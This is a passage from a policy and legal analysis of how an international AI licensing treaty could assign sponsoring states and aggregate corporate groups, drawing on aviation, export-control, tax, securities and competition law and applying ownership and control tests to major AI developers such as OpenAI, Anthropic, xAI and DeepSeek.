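Air agreements give the other state much more power. Under the traditional clause, if Alder names an airline to fly a route to Birch, Birch may refuse or revoke permission unless nationals of Alder hold "substantial ownership and effective control" of the airline. Governments wanted to keep a third country's airline from getting routes that country hadn't negotiated.

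The clause made mergers across borders awkward. When British Airways and Iberia came under one holding company in 2011, they protected their routes by giving most of the votes in each airline to a trust or company from its home country. This preserved each airline's required nationality while the shared parent received the commercial benefit, so whether the airlines met the "effective control" test depended on how closely foreign governments wanted to examine the arrangement.

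In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, recommended replacing the older clause. Under the new clause, the airline must have its principal place of business in the state that names it, and that state must keep "effective regulatory control". Evidence of a principal place of business includes buildings and equipment, taxes paid, aircraft registered there and local staff in management. Evidence of regulatory control includes a valid operating licence and continuing safety inspections. Many agreements still use the older clause, and the United States still requires that Americans hold at least 75 percent of an American airline's votes.

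The replacement would suit AI licensing better than the original because Tarn's nationality would depend on where its people work and which regulator inspects them, and a foreign investor could buy shares without changing it. The treaty would have to adapt the list of evidence, since a developer's staff, chips and model weights can be in three different countries. Staff are the best guide to where decisions are made. The treaty should also keep other parties' right to object, which the *Saiga* judgment denied for ships.

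### Headquarters and ultimate parents

The American rules on AI chips tie a company to a state through its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters. Wise, Leonard and Young's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the test to November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company tied in this way to Macau or to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The requirement applies wherever the company itself operates.

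That left Chinese developers apparently free to rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. By National Law Review's calculation in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a foreign data centre would exceed the rule's limit by giving such companies the use of 758 Nvidia H100 chips. An exporter who knows of the arrangement then needs a licence to supply the data centre. Linked data centres count together, so splitting the capacity between them doesn't avoid the limit. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in online shops, is exempt if the exporter files a report.

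The duty also continues after the chips are sold, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it applies to a data centre operator that had no part in importing them. A Malaysian operator would therefore need American permission to begin renting large amounts of computing power to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer.

Both links can be vague. The Federal Register text's opening summary uses "headquartered in" and "ultimate parent" without explaining what makes an office the headquarters or how much of a company its parent must own. Law firms describe the parent test differently. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as covering companies "ultimately owned by" a company headquartered in a listed country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026),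 a note to the rule appears to extend "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

That note tells exporters to find out how a data centre screens its customers, including whether people or companies in the listed places own or control those customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt. The stated reason, quoted in National Law Review, is to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

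The difference would matter if a Chinese company held 40 percent of Wick and could appoint most of its board. Milbank's wording would probably leave Wick out, but Holland & Knight's reading would cover it. The rule's only 50 percent figure doesn't settle the question, because it measures use of computing power rather than ownership. BIS says its 2023 control already applied where one listed-country company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

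The wording needs care because a spinoff could take a laboratory outside the licence requirement. Suppose a Chinese parent gives the shares in its Singapore laboratory to its own shareholders and moves the laboratory's managers to Singapore. The laboratory then has no parent company, and its headquarters are outside the listed countries. The ownership screening might still reveal Chinese owners, but the licence requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents. A literal reading might also miss direct ownership by a person in China, because a person isn't a parent company. The test helps little in judging Megaspeed, because its recorded parent is a Singapore company.

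The rule covers one arrangement with no ownership link. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule extends to a customer from an unlisted country that trains or supplies models for a user in a listed one. If Wick trained a model in Thailand for a Chinese developer, the exporter would have to check who the work was for as well as who owned Wick.

The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories make on companies that design chips. National Law Review reports that factories must look separately at a designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters. A designer can't avoid the rule by moving only one of them. The headquarters test can also benefit a company. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Sellers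 must then report each recipient's ultimate parent every month. A group could gain by appearing American on one form and by not appearing Chinese on another, and the monthly reports give officials a way to notice changes.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for all of this. The agency used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access hasn't become law. Oddly, the new control also applies only to foreign data centres, so National Law Review finds that it doesn't cover those inside the United States.

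Even if the rule survives, it makes the United States a supervisor of chips, not of developers. The United States can deny a Chinese laboratory computing power in Malaysia, but it isn't responsible for what the laboratory does. The rule is a good model for the treaty duties of states that supply or host computing power, but a poor one for choosing which state sponsors a developer.

### Two claims, or none

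Suppose Alder and Birch both want to license Tarn. Under the seabed regime, both would sponsor it. The 2011 opinion treats multiple sponsors as jointly and severally liable, so either can be held responsible for all the damage they are liable for. This discourages each state from leaving the work to the other. But if either can withdraw, Tarn's licence depends on the more cautious government. The two regulators may also give conflicting orders during an emergency.

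Tax treaties use a different method when a company is tax resident in two states. Since 2017, the OECD's model treaty has required the two tax authorities to try to agree on one state, based on where the company is managed, where it is incorporated and other relevant facts. If they don't agree, the company can lose the treaty's benefits. An equivalent rule for AI licences would prevent Tarn from starting a covered run until Alder and Birch agree which of them is responsible. Tarn would then have a strong reason to organise itself so that the answer is obvious.

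A workable order of priority would start with the state where the ultimate parent's senior managers decide on training, here Birch. Birch would be the lead sponsor, and the group's single computing allowance would be counted there. Cedar would have to inspect the chips. Alder would have to hand over company records and enforce penalties against Tarn Holdings, and Dorn would have to do the same for the woman and her trust. If two states still disagreed, a panel would have to decide, and any allowance should stay frozen until the panel ruled.

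The opposite problem arises when every state has a reason to decline responsibility for a company. Birch may not want to answer for a reckless company, and Alder may argue that the company has only a registered address there. Under the seabed model, a company without a sponsoring state gets no contract, which is the right default. For AI, that default needs a matching duty on every other party to the treaty, because an unlicensed developer can start work with rented chips, which are harder to notice than a seabed miner's ship.

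If a sponsoring state withdraws after a developer has finished training a model, somebody still has to guard the weights, a problem that doesn't arise in mining. The seabed mining rules set a notice period of up to six months. A developer could use that time to finish a dangerous training run, yet six months is too short for a developer that has a model worth stealing and can't find another sponsor. The treaty should stop new training as soon as the sponsor gives notice, and keep the old sponsor responsible for the weights until another state takes over or inspectors hold them.

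Developers could still move to a state outside the treaty, as The Metals Company did in effect by applying for a permit in the United States. No rule for choosing a sponsor can reach them, but a ban can rest on more kinds of connection to a state than a licence does. A party could forbid unlicensed covered training by any company registered there, managed from there or controlled by its nationals, and by anyone using chips on its territory. Several states would then have power over the same run, which would complicate licensing but make it easier to stop the run.

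## The tests applied to today's AI developers

States can divide up licensing, or enforce a ban on unlicensed training, only if they can tell who controls each developer. In late 2026 this is easy for DeepSeek, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, which each have a parent company or a founder with most of the votes. It is hard for OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, which have no majority owner. In each of these three, a body with a minority stake, or none, chooses or nominates most of the directors.

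Four tests are worth applying to all seven developers: 50 percent ownership; 25 percent beneficial ownership, or control by other means; effective control; and the access rights that CFIUS looks for in smaller investments, applied here to investors of any nationality.

### Developers with a clear controller

Chinese company records showed in early 2025 that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, controlled about 84 percent of the company, mostly through a partnership. New investors would have to own about 40 percent of the enlarged company before his share fell to half. Liang also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought thousands of Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. A rule that covered only DeepSeek and its majority-owned subsidiaries would leave out the fund and its chips, while a rule that covered companies under common control would include them.

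SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so it is xAI's parent under every test. Before the merger, Elon Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes, according to filings with the US communications regulator. SpaceX later listed on the stock market, raising $75 billion according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The merger and the listing diluted existing holders, but not nearly enough to end Musk's voting majority. A 50 percent test that counts only shares would therefore identify SpaceX as xAI's parent but would not identify Musk as the person who controls it.

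It is harder to settle whether Musk's other companies belong in the same group. Tesla trains its own driving models, and he owns well under half of it. In January 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk, with a 21.9 percent stake, had controlled Tesla for the purposes of his 2018 pay award. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy, and it did not decide whether he had controlled the company. A licensing authority that agreed with the judge would have to add Tesla's computing power to xAI's.

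Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of the votes at Meta in spring 2025 with less than 14 percent of the shares. This gap between votes and shares matters little for deciding which companies count, because Meta's AI work takes place inside its own corporate group. Meta's stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, matters more. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in non-voting shares, and Scale's chief executive moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale is one percentage point short of being Meta's affiliate under a 50 percent rule.

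Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. In early 2025 Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had roughly 27 and 25 percent of its votes, with about 3 percent of its shares each. Neither has a majority alone. Page meets a 25 percent test based on votes, while a small share sale could move Brin below that threshold.

Alphabet's computing power is hard to count because Google rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. If a treaty counted all the chips a corporate group owns toward that group's total, Anthropic's training runs on Google's chips would count toward Alphabet's. The treaty should instead count computing power toward whoever uses it and require the owner to report large customers.

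### OpenAI

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received 26 percent of the operating company, OpenAI Group, while Microsoft had about 27 percent and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It also kept a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, and Delaware's attorney general relied on that power in letting the reorganisation proceed.

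The foundation and Microsoft each held just over 25 percent of OpenAI, which has raised more money since. If new investors bought a tenth of the enlarged company and neither holder bought more shares, the foundation would fall to 23.4 percent and Microsoft to 24.3, but their rights over OpenAI would stay the same.

OpenAI's foundation has no owners, so a beneficial ownership file would have to name its directors, who choose the company's board. Most of them also sat on that board when OpenAI reorganised, so in practice they were appointing themselves. A regulator would have to check how many people served on only one of the boards before recording the foundation as an independent controller.

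Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board. It had a non-voting observer from late 2023 but gave up the position in July 2024. Its access comes from contracts. Under the terms of October 2025, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products, including the models' weights, until 2032. It could also pursue artificial general intelligence on its own. Until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached that goal, however, the terms capped the computing power of any models Microsoft built for that purpose with OpenAI's technology. The fact that two companies wrote a computing limit into a private contract is some evidence that such limits are workable.

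OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, so there is no prospectus listing what its other investors can veto.

### Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It has separated money, votes and board seats almost completely. The table summarizes the share classes in the amended prospectus that Anthropic (2026) filed two days before trading began.

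| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F (a single share) | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
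| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and the general vote fills the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus and credits a bot as co-author. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board.

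It is unclear whether the trust or the founders control Anthropic. Under EU merger law, the power to appoint more than half of a board normally confers control, which points to the trust. But one of the trust's four seats carries an extra approval requirement, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some governance requirements, but that label is about votes and doesn't show who would win a dispute with the trust.

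The founders' power can also end. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The trust would then keep its board majority without the shareholders who could overrule it. Control of a licensed developer would have shifted about a year and a half after a resignation, with no sale for a screening authority to review. A treaty should require the developer to report the resignation that starts the 90-day period.

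No Anthropic founder comes near 25 percent. Each held between 241 and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is under 2 percent of the company. Each also has one vote in the founders' company, and an equal seventh of its 50.1 percent is about 7 percent. A beneficial ownership register would name the founders only if the country added together the stakes of people who vote through a common vehicle. The register might also understate the voting power of Dario Amodei, the chief executive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let him vote shares belonging to charities.

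After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, all in Class N shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake fell by less than a fifth of a percentage point when the underwriters bought 147 million extra shares, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 20 November. Amazon also has notes that it can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, presumably measured on a different count of the shares. Amazon chose not to waive this cap, though it could have. Full conversion would give it 23.6 percent.

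Amazon and Google also supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much computing power it uses. Lichtenberg reports that sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that these partners may learn things about its operations that would help them compete.

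Any test based on ownership percentage would miss Broadcom's position in Anthropic. Zinner reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, roughly 0.1 percent of the total. It has also committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period.

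Zinner points out that such contractual rights don't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The public copies can't settle the matter either, because the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's are redacted, so a licensing authority would need the full contracts.

### Alibaba

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. No shareholder held close to 25 percent of it in 2025. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers and founders with 17 members in mid-2025, can nominate a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint a temporary replacement. Removing the partnership's nomination right takes 95 percent of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting.

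The partnership has less control over the board than the OpenAI Foundation does, because shareholders can reject its candidates. But shareholders can't nominate their own for the majority of seats, so the partnership looks close to having effective control in practice. The partners are mostly the company's own managers, so a regulator that named them would learn little new.

Alibaba also invests in rivals. It reported owning about 36 percent of Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, as of March 2024, although later funding rounds have probably reduced that stake. A treaty that linked companies at 25 percent ownership would have treated these two competing Chinese laboratories as one developer at that date.

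### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities with access to confidential contracts have examined four of these relationships, or ones very like them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave. He returned within five days under a new board.

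In March 2025, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019. It found that this influence was at a high level but had not grown into de facto control, which would have counted as a new merger. The CMA weighed OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's computing power and Microsoft's part in the events of November 2023, when Sam Altman was removed and then reinstated as OpenAI's chief executive. In January 2025, while the inquiry was still open, the two companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI could get more computing power elsewhere. The CMA closed the case but added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

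The CMA's view of Microsoft therefore depended partly on when it decided. If it had ruled a year earlier, when OpenAI depended more on Microsoft as a supplier, the case for control would have been stronger. The terms changed again in October 2025, when Microsoft lost its right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts first, but OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A licensing authority would have to set a date for assessing control and specify which later changes would require a new assessment.

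Germany's Federal Cartel Office took a similar view of the facts in November 2023. It considered that Microsoft's 2019 investment had already given the company competitively significant influence, but OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at that time, so German merger control didn't apply. The office said it would look again if Microsoft increased its influence. The European Commission, which needed to find decisive influence, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The three authorities mostly agreed on what Microsoft could do but applied different legal thresholds.

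In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of any relevant UK market was below 25 percent, so the CMA had no power to go further.

That reasoning would be hard to repeat. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's worldwide revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The UK has since raised its turnover threshold to £100 million (roughly $130 million), which is still less than 1 percent of that quarter's revenue.

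In November 2024 the CMA weighed Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic, its lending and its supply of computing power, and found that Google had not acquired material influence over the company. Google's shares still carry no general vote, which supports the same finding today. But its spending contract with Anthropic is now far larger than anything the CMA examined, and that size matters if Google can threaten to withdraw as a supplier.

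The CMA took its broadest view of what counts as an acquisition in the case of Microsoft and Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. It bought no shares, and Inflection remained a separate company. In September 2024 the CMA decided that merger law applied because the team and its know-how were part of a business, which Microsoft had acquired. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. Germany's competition office agreed in November 2024 that such a deal could count as a merger, but again found too little business in Germany to review it.

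American officials haven't ruled on control. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The study found that the cloud companies had gained shares of equity and revenue, along with some consultation, control and exclusivity rights. They had also gained sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the study as the agency's chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. A conflict of interest is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't show who decides what a developer trains.

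### Where the tests disagree

The table shows how the tests apply to the main holders. If anyone qualifies under the beneficial ownership test, the cell lists the people a regulator would record.

| Holder and developer | Position and date | 50% ownership | 25% beneficial ownership | Effective control | Access rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation in OpenAI | 26%; appoints the board (October 2025) | No | The foundation's directors, as controllers | Yes | Yes |
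| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27%; no board seat (October 2025) | No | Nobody | No, on the CMA's finding of March 2025 | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust in Anthropic | No claim on profits; elects 4 of 7 directors (November 2026) | No | The trustees, as controllers | Probably | Yes |
| Founders' company in Anthropic | No claim on profits; 50.1% of the general vote (November 2026) | Only if votes count | The founders, if their votes are combined | Arguable | Yes |
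| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting (November 2026) | No | Nobody | Unlikely | Probably |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting (November 2026) | No | Nobody | Unlikely | Probably |
| Alphabet in Google DeepMind | 100% (2026) | Yes | Page, and Brin at about 25% of votes (early 2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Zuckerberg in Meta | About 61% of votes, under 14% of shares (spring 2025) | Only if votes count | Zuckerberg | Yes | Yes |
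| SpaceX in xAI | 100% (February 2026) | Yes | Musk | Yes | Yes |
| Liang in DeepSeek | About 84% (early 2025) | Yes | Liang | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Partnership in Alibaba | Nominates most directors (2025) | No | Arguably the partners | Arguable | Yes |

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust each choose most of a board in order to protect a mission, but the accounting test of control would treat them differently. The foundation has power over OpenAI and a 26 percent share of its results, so it meets the conditions of IFRS 10. The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic and would fail the condition about variable returns, as would the Class F share taken alone. Under an agreement that relied on consolidated accounts, a company worth more than a trillion dollars could be treated as having no controller.

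Microsoft owned slightly more of OpenAI than the foundation did, but it can't choose any of OpenAI's directors. If a treaty applied the 25 percent threshold to companies instead of people, Microsoft and OpenAI would have counted as one developer in October 2025 but might not now.

The results for Amazon and Google under the access test are only probable because the evidence comes from different kinds of documents. Seeing a developer's prices and sales terms doesn't meet a test about technical information. The FTC staff found that partners received technical information, but their study predates the 2026 contracts. An investor that hosts a model on its own servers may hold a copy of the weights without having the right to examine them, and a treaty clause would have to specify whether this counts as access.

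### Which investors would become part of the developer

A 50 percent ownership test would not count any of the large minority investors as part of a covered developer. An effective control test would add the mission bodies and Anthropic's founders but, based on regulators' findings so far, no cloud company. An access rights test would count Microsoft as part of OpenAI, and probably Amazon and Google as part of Anthropic.

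Those additions would make Anthropic and Google DeepMind one developer, because Google and Google DeepMind belong to the same group. Microsoft bought Anthropic shares alongside Google in November 2026. If Microsoft gained enough access through that purchase, or through its role in selling Anthropic's models, OpenAI would become part of the same developer. The three competing laboratories would then share one licence and one allowance of computing power.

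This result is clearly unwanted. A rule based on access could also give Google control that it now lacks over Anthropic, its competitor. If Google had to answer for Anthropic's breaches, it would reasonably demand the right to inspect Anthropic's training runs and stop risky ones.

Leaving these investors out would also be a mistake. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's weights and could build on them with its own staff and chips. The better approach is to base an investor's duties on what it does with the material it receives. Microsoft would need its own authorisation before using OpenAI's weights in a covered training run, and both companies would have to tell the regulator what they had exchanged. The same disclosure should include a supplier's rights to suspend chips or financing.

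The mission bodies, meaning the trustees and the foundation's directors, need a separate rule. A regulator should know who they are, because they can replace the people who run the developer. But a government that could veto trustees through a fitness check might use that power to get a friendlier board. The treaty should limit objections to a published list of grounds, such as a past breach of its terms or undisclosed ties to a rival, and should let another party's inspectors review each objection.

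## Rules against splitting a developer into several companies

If the agreement measured each of Tarn's companies separately, Tarn could go unlicensed even if the regulator knew everyone who runs it. Aggregation is the obvious remedy, but the clause has to specify what to add up and across which companies.

### Two splits worked through

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers "an individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If three sister companies each spend $400 million a year, the clause covers none of them. If it counted affiliates' spending together, the total would be $1.2 billion and it would cover all three.

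A plain sum can overstate a group's spending. If Tarn Research's $400 million includes $250 million in rent for Tarn Compute's chips, the sum counts that money again when Tarn Compute spends it on electricity and hardware. The group spent $950 million, which is below the trigger. A clause should therefore exclude payments between affiliates.

In the second split, four affiliates each supply a quarter of a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold of 10^26. The table compares this with a group whose four companies each train a separate, smaller model.

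| What the rule counts | One run split four ways | Four separate models of 3 × 10^25 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own computing power | 3 × 10^25: no licence | 3 × 10^25: no licence |
| All affiliates' computing power for one model | 1.2 × 10^26: licence needed | 3 × 10^25: no licence |
| All affiliates' computing power in a year | 1.2 × 10^26: licence needed | 1.2 × 10^26: licence needed |

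The middle row is the best trigger for a licence because it is based on the individual model. The bottom row would make a group with many modest models apply for a licence meant for large ones. The bottom row suits an annual allowance of computing power, because a group could otherwise collect one allowance for each of its companies.

### The global minimum tax

Tax authorities already aggregate corporate groups on a large scale. OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) contains model rules for a 15 percent minimum tax on large multinationals' profits in each country. The rules apply to a group whose ultimate parent reports consolidated revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the previous four years. The rules would cover three sister companies that each have €300 million in revenue from outside customers, because their parent's accounts show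 €900 million.

A group consists of the companies that the ultimate parent consolidates. A subsidiary still belongs to the group if it is left out of the consolidated accounts because it is small or because the parent plans to sell it. If the parent prepares no consolidated accounts, the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2022/2523* (2022), which brings the tax into EU law, uses the accounts that the parent would have had to prepare. The directive also covers large groups that operate in only one member state, whereas the OECD rules require at least one company or branch abroad. An AI agreement should follow the directive here, since a group can train a covered model within a single country.

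The tax rules have the same gap as the accounting test. Their definition of "entity" excludes human beings, so two companies that one woman owns directly don't seem to form a group. A trust that prepares separate accounts counts as an entity, so the trust above Tarn Holdings might qualify as the ultimate parent. An AI agreement could close the gap by letting a natural person count as a group's ultimate parent.

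The OECD rules are also lenient when a group breaks up. Each new group must reach €750 million in revenue, either in the first year after the split or in two of the years that follow. A group with €1.2 billion that divided into three equal and independent parts would apparently leave the regime. That is reasonable for a tax, because the parts are smaller businesses. But if an AI developer splits into three laboratories that each keep a copy of the same weights, the treaty should keep counting them together until they show that they have stopped working together.

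Two other features are worth borrowing or adapting:

- Two parent companies can agree by contract to run their businesses as one, without either owning the other. The tax rules treat such a "dual-listed arrangement" as a single group, so there is a precedent for aggregation without shares.
- A joint venture that a group half owns but doesn't consolidate counts as a separate group, and the parent pays its share of any extra tax. Parents can divide a tax bill this way, but they can't each answer for half of an unlawful training run.

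The revenue test would be too slow for AI. A laboratory could train a dangerous model before its revenue reached €750 million in one year, let alone two. Planned spending or computing power would have to trigger the licence instead.

States can negotiate exemptions that weaken even a precise definition of a group. In January 2026 the OECD published a package that lets groups with American parents opt out of the two main rules for charging the global minimum tax across borders. They still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned there. A&O Shearman notes that the United States was the only country the OECD had so far accepted for this exemption, which requires a country to have sufficiently robust tax rules of its own. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements* (2026), the European Commission confirmed that member states should apply the package.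 A powerful state could demand a similar exemption for its AI developers, arguing that its domestic licences are strict enough. The other parties should decide whether the licences are strict enough, and should be able to withdraw the exemption.

### Shareholders who act as one

Aggregation by corporate group doesn't cover people who cooperate without a common owner. American securities law has a rule for shareholders who do this. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it, and it treats people who act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of the shares as one person. Three funds with 4 percent each would not have to disclose their holdings if they acted separately, but as a group they hold 12 percent and must do so.

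The agreement need not be in writing, so courts often infer it from meetings and patterns of trading, which can take years. In a dispute over the American railway company CSX, a trial judge found in 2008 that two hedge funds had formed a group. In 2011 an appeals court sent the question back to him for more precise findings about what the funds had agreed to do with their shares.

Still, the securities rule specifies what people must do together to count as a group, while New York's AI law doesn't. An AI treaty could cover persons who cooperate, by agreement or understanding, to train a covered model, and who jointly decide how to train it or jointly own the result. This would exclude a cloud provider that only rents out chips.

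The UK's Takeover Code, which governs bids for British listed companies, presumes that a company acts in concert with its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies unless they show otherwise. The same presumption in an AI treaty would spare regulators from proving an understanding among affiliates, which rarely need to put one in writing.

### Looking at conduct

Two companies with different shareholders can still operate as one laboratory. American labour law has long dealt with similar cases, because an employer can divide its business to avoid a union or a legal duty. The National Labor Relations Board may treat separate companies as a single employer. It considers how far their operations interlock, whether they share managers, who controls labour relations, and who owns them, and no single factor is decisive.

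For AI developers, four kinds of conduct would be most informative.

| Conduct | Points towards one developer | Has an ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Both companies continue training the same unreleased model | One company runs the other's finished model for customers |
| Staff | The same people design training runs for both | A researcher changes jobs |
| Computing contracts | One guarantees the other's chip rental, or they swap capacity | Both rent from the same cloud provider |
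| Training decisions | One committee approves runs at both | Both follow the same published safety standard |

Two companies should count as one developer only if they make training decisions jointly, and the other three factors should serve as evidence of those joint decisions. Otherwise the test could merge rival laboratories through a shared investor, as a test based on access rights could. The conduct test would treat Microsoft and OpenAI as separate developers, despite Microsoft's licence to the weights, unless other evidence showed that they decided on training together.

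Companies could adapt by agreeing on a complete training plan before they separate and holding no joint meetings afterwards. The clause should therefore count a common plan as a joint decision, regardless of when the companies made it.

### Formal partners and ordinary research

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes ignoring the computing power behind open models that a developer obtains free from others. Its proposal to count formal partners as one developer makes more sense in light of this exemption. Without such a safeguard, Tarn's four affiliates could exploit the exemption. The first could train a model for 3 × 10^25 operations and publish the partly trained weights. The second could download them, train for another 3 × 10^25 and publish again. After all four had done this, the model would have been trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but each company would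 report only 3 × 10^25.

The paper suggests that regulators might still count open resources that the same developer released shortly before development began, for example within six months. Combined with the partnership rule, this would stop the relay if the companies had a contract. Sister companies don't need a contract because their parent can instruct them, so the definition has to include affiliates too. A group could also get around the rule by waiting six months between rounds, though its model would become outdated in the meantime.

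A developer can also divide distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's output, between affiliates. Under the paper's approach, the larger model's computing power counts towards the smaller one's total, so Tarn gains nothing by splitting the work. The paper also recommends independent triggers for cost and computing power. The cost trigger helps when a company buys answers from an outside model, because the company may not know how much computing power went into them but will know what it paid.

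Formal partnership would be a poor test on its own, because researchers often sign agreements with each other. A university might help Tarn test a model and help Wick build a dataset. If all formal partners counted as one developer, the university's agreements would make Tarn and Wick a single developer. Partners in a joint project should therefore count as one developer only for the model that project produces.

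A treaty could also exempt minor partners from holding the licence, such as those that supply under 5 percent of the computing power and have no vote on training. Their contributions would still have to count towards the total. Otherwise 25 partners supplying 4 percent each could complete the largest run in the world without a licence. *Practical Principles* leaves crowdsourced and federated projects, in which many participants train parts of a model on their own machines, to later standards. The simplest rule for those projects is to license the organiser, since thousands of volunteers can't each hold a share of a licence.

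### Buying the team and leaving the company

Large technology companies have obtained start-ups' technology without creating any lasting tie to the start-ups, by hiring their founders and researchers and paying for a licence while the start-ups carry on under other managers. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) listed several of these deals in a letter urging American competition authorities to scrutinise them. *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 ‘인재 인수’*, by the Korean journalist 이, describes what happened to the companies left behind.

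| Deal | What moved to the buyer | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Most of the staff and a right to use the models | A company that turned to AI for businesses |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | A co-founder, some researchers and a technology licence | An independent company selling to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders, some researchers and a non-exclusive licence | The company, in which Google says it holds no shares |
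| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | The chief executive, a co-founder, research staff and a non-exclusive licence | The product, brand and customers |
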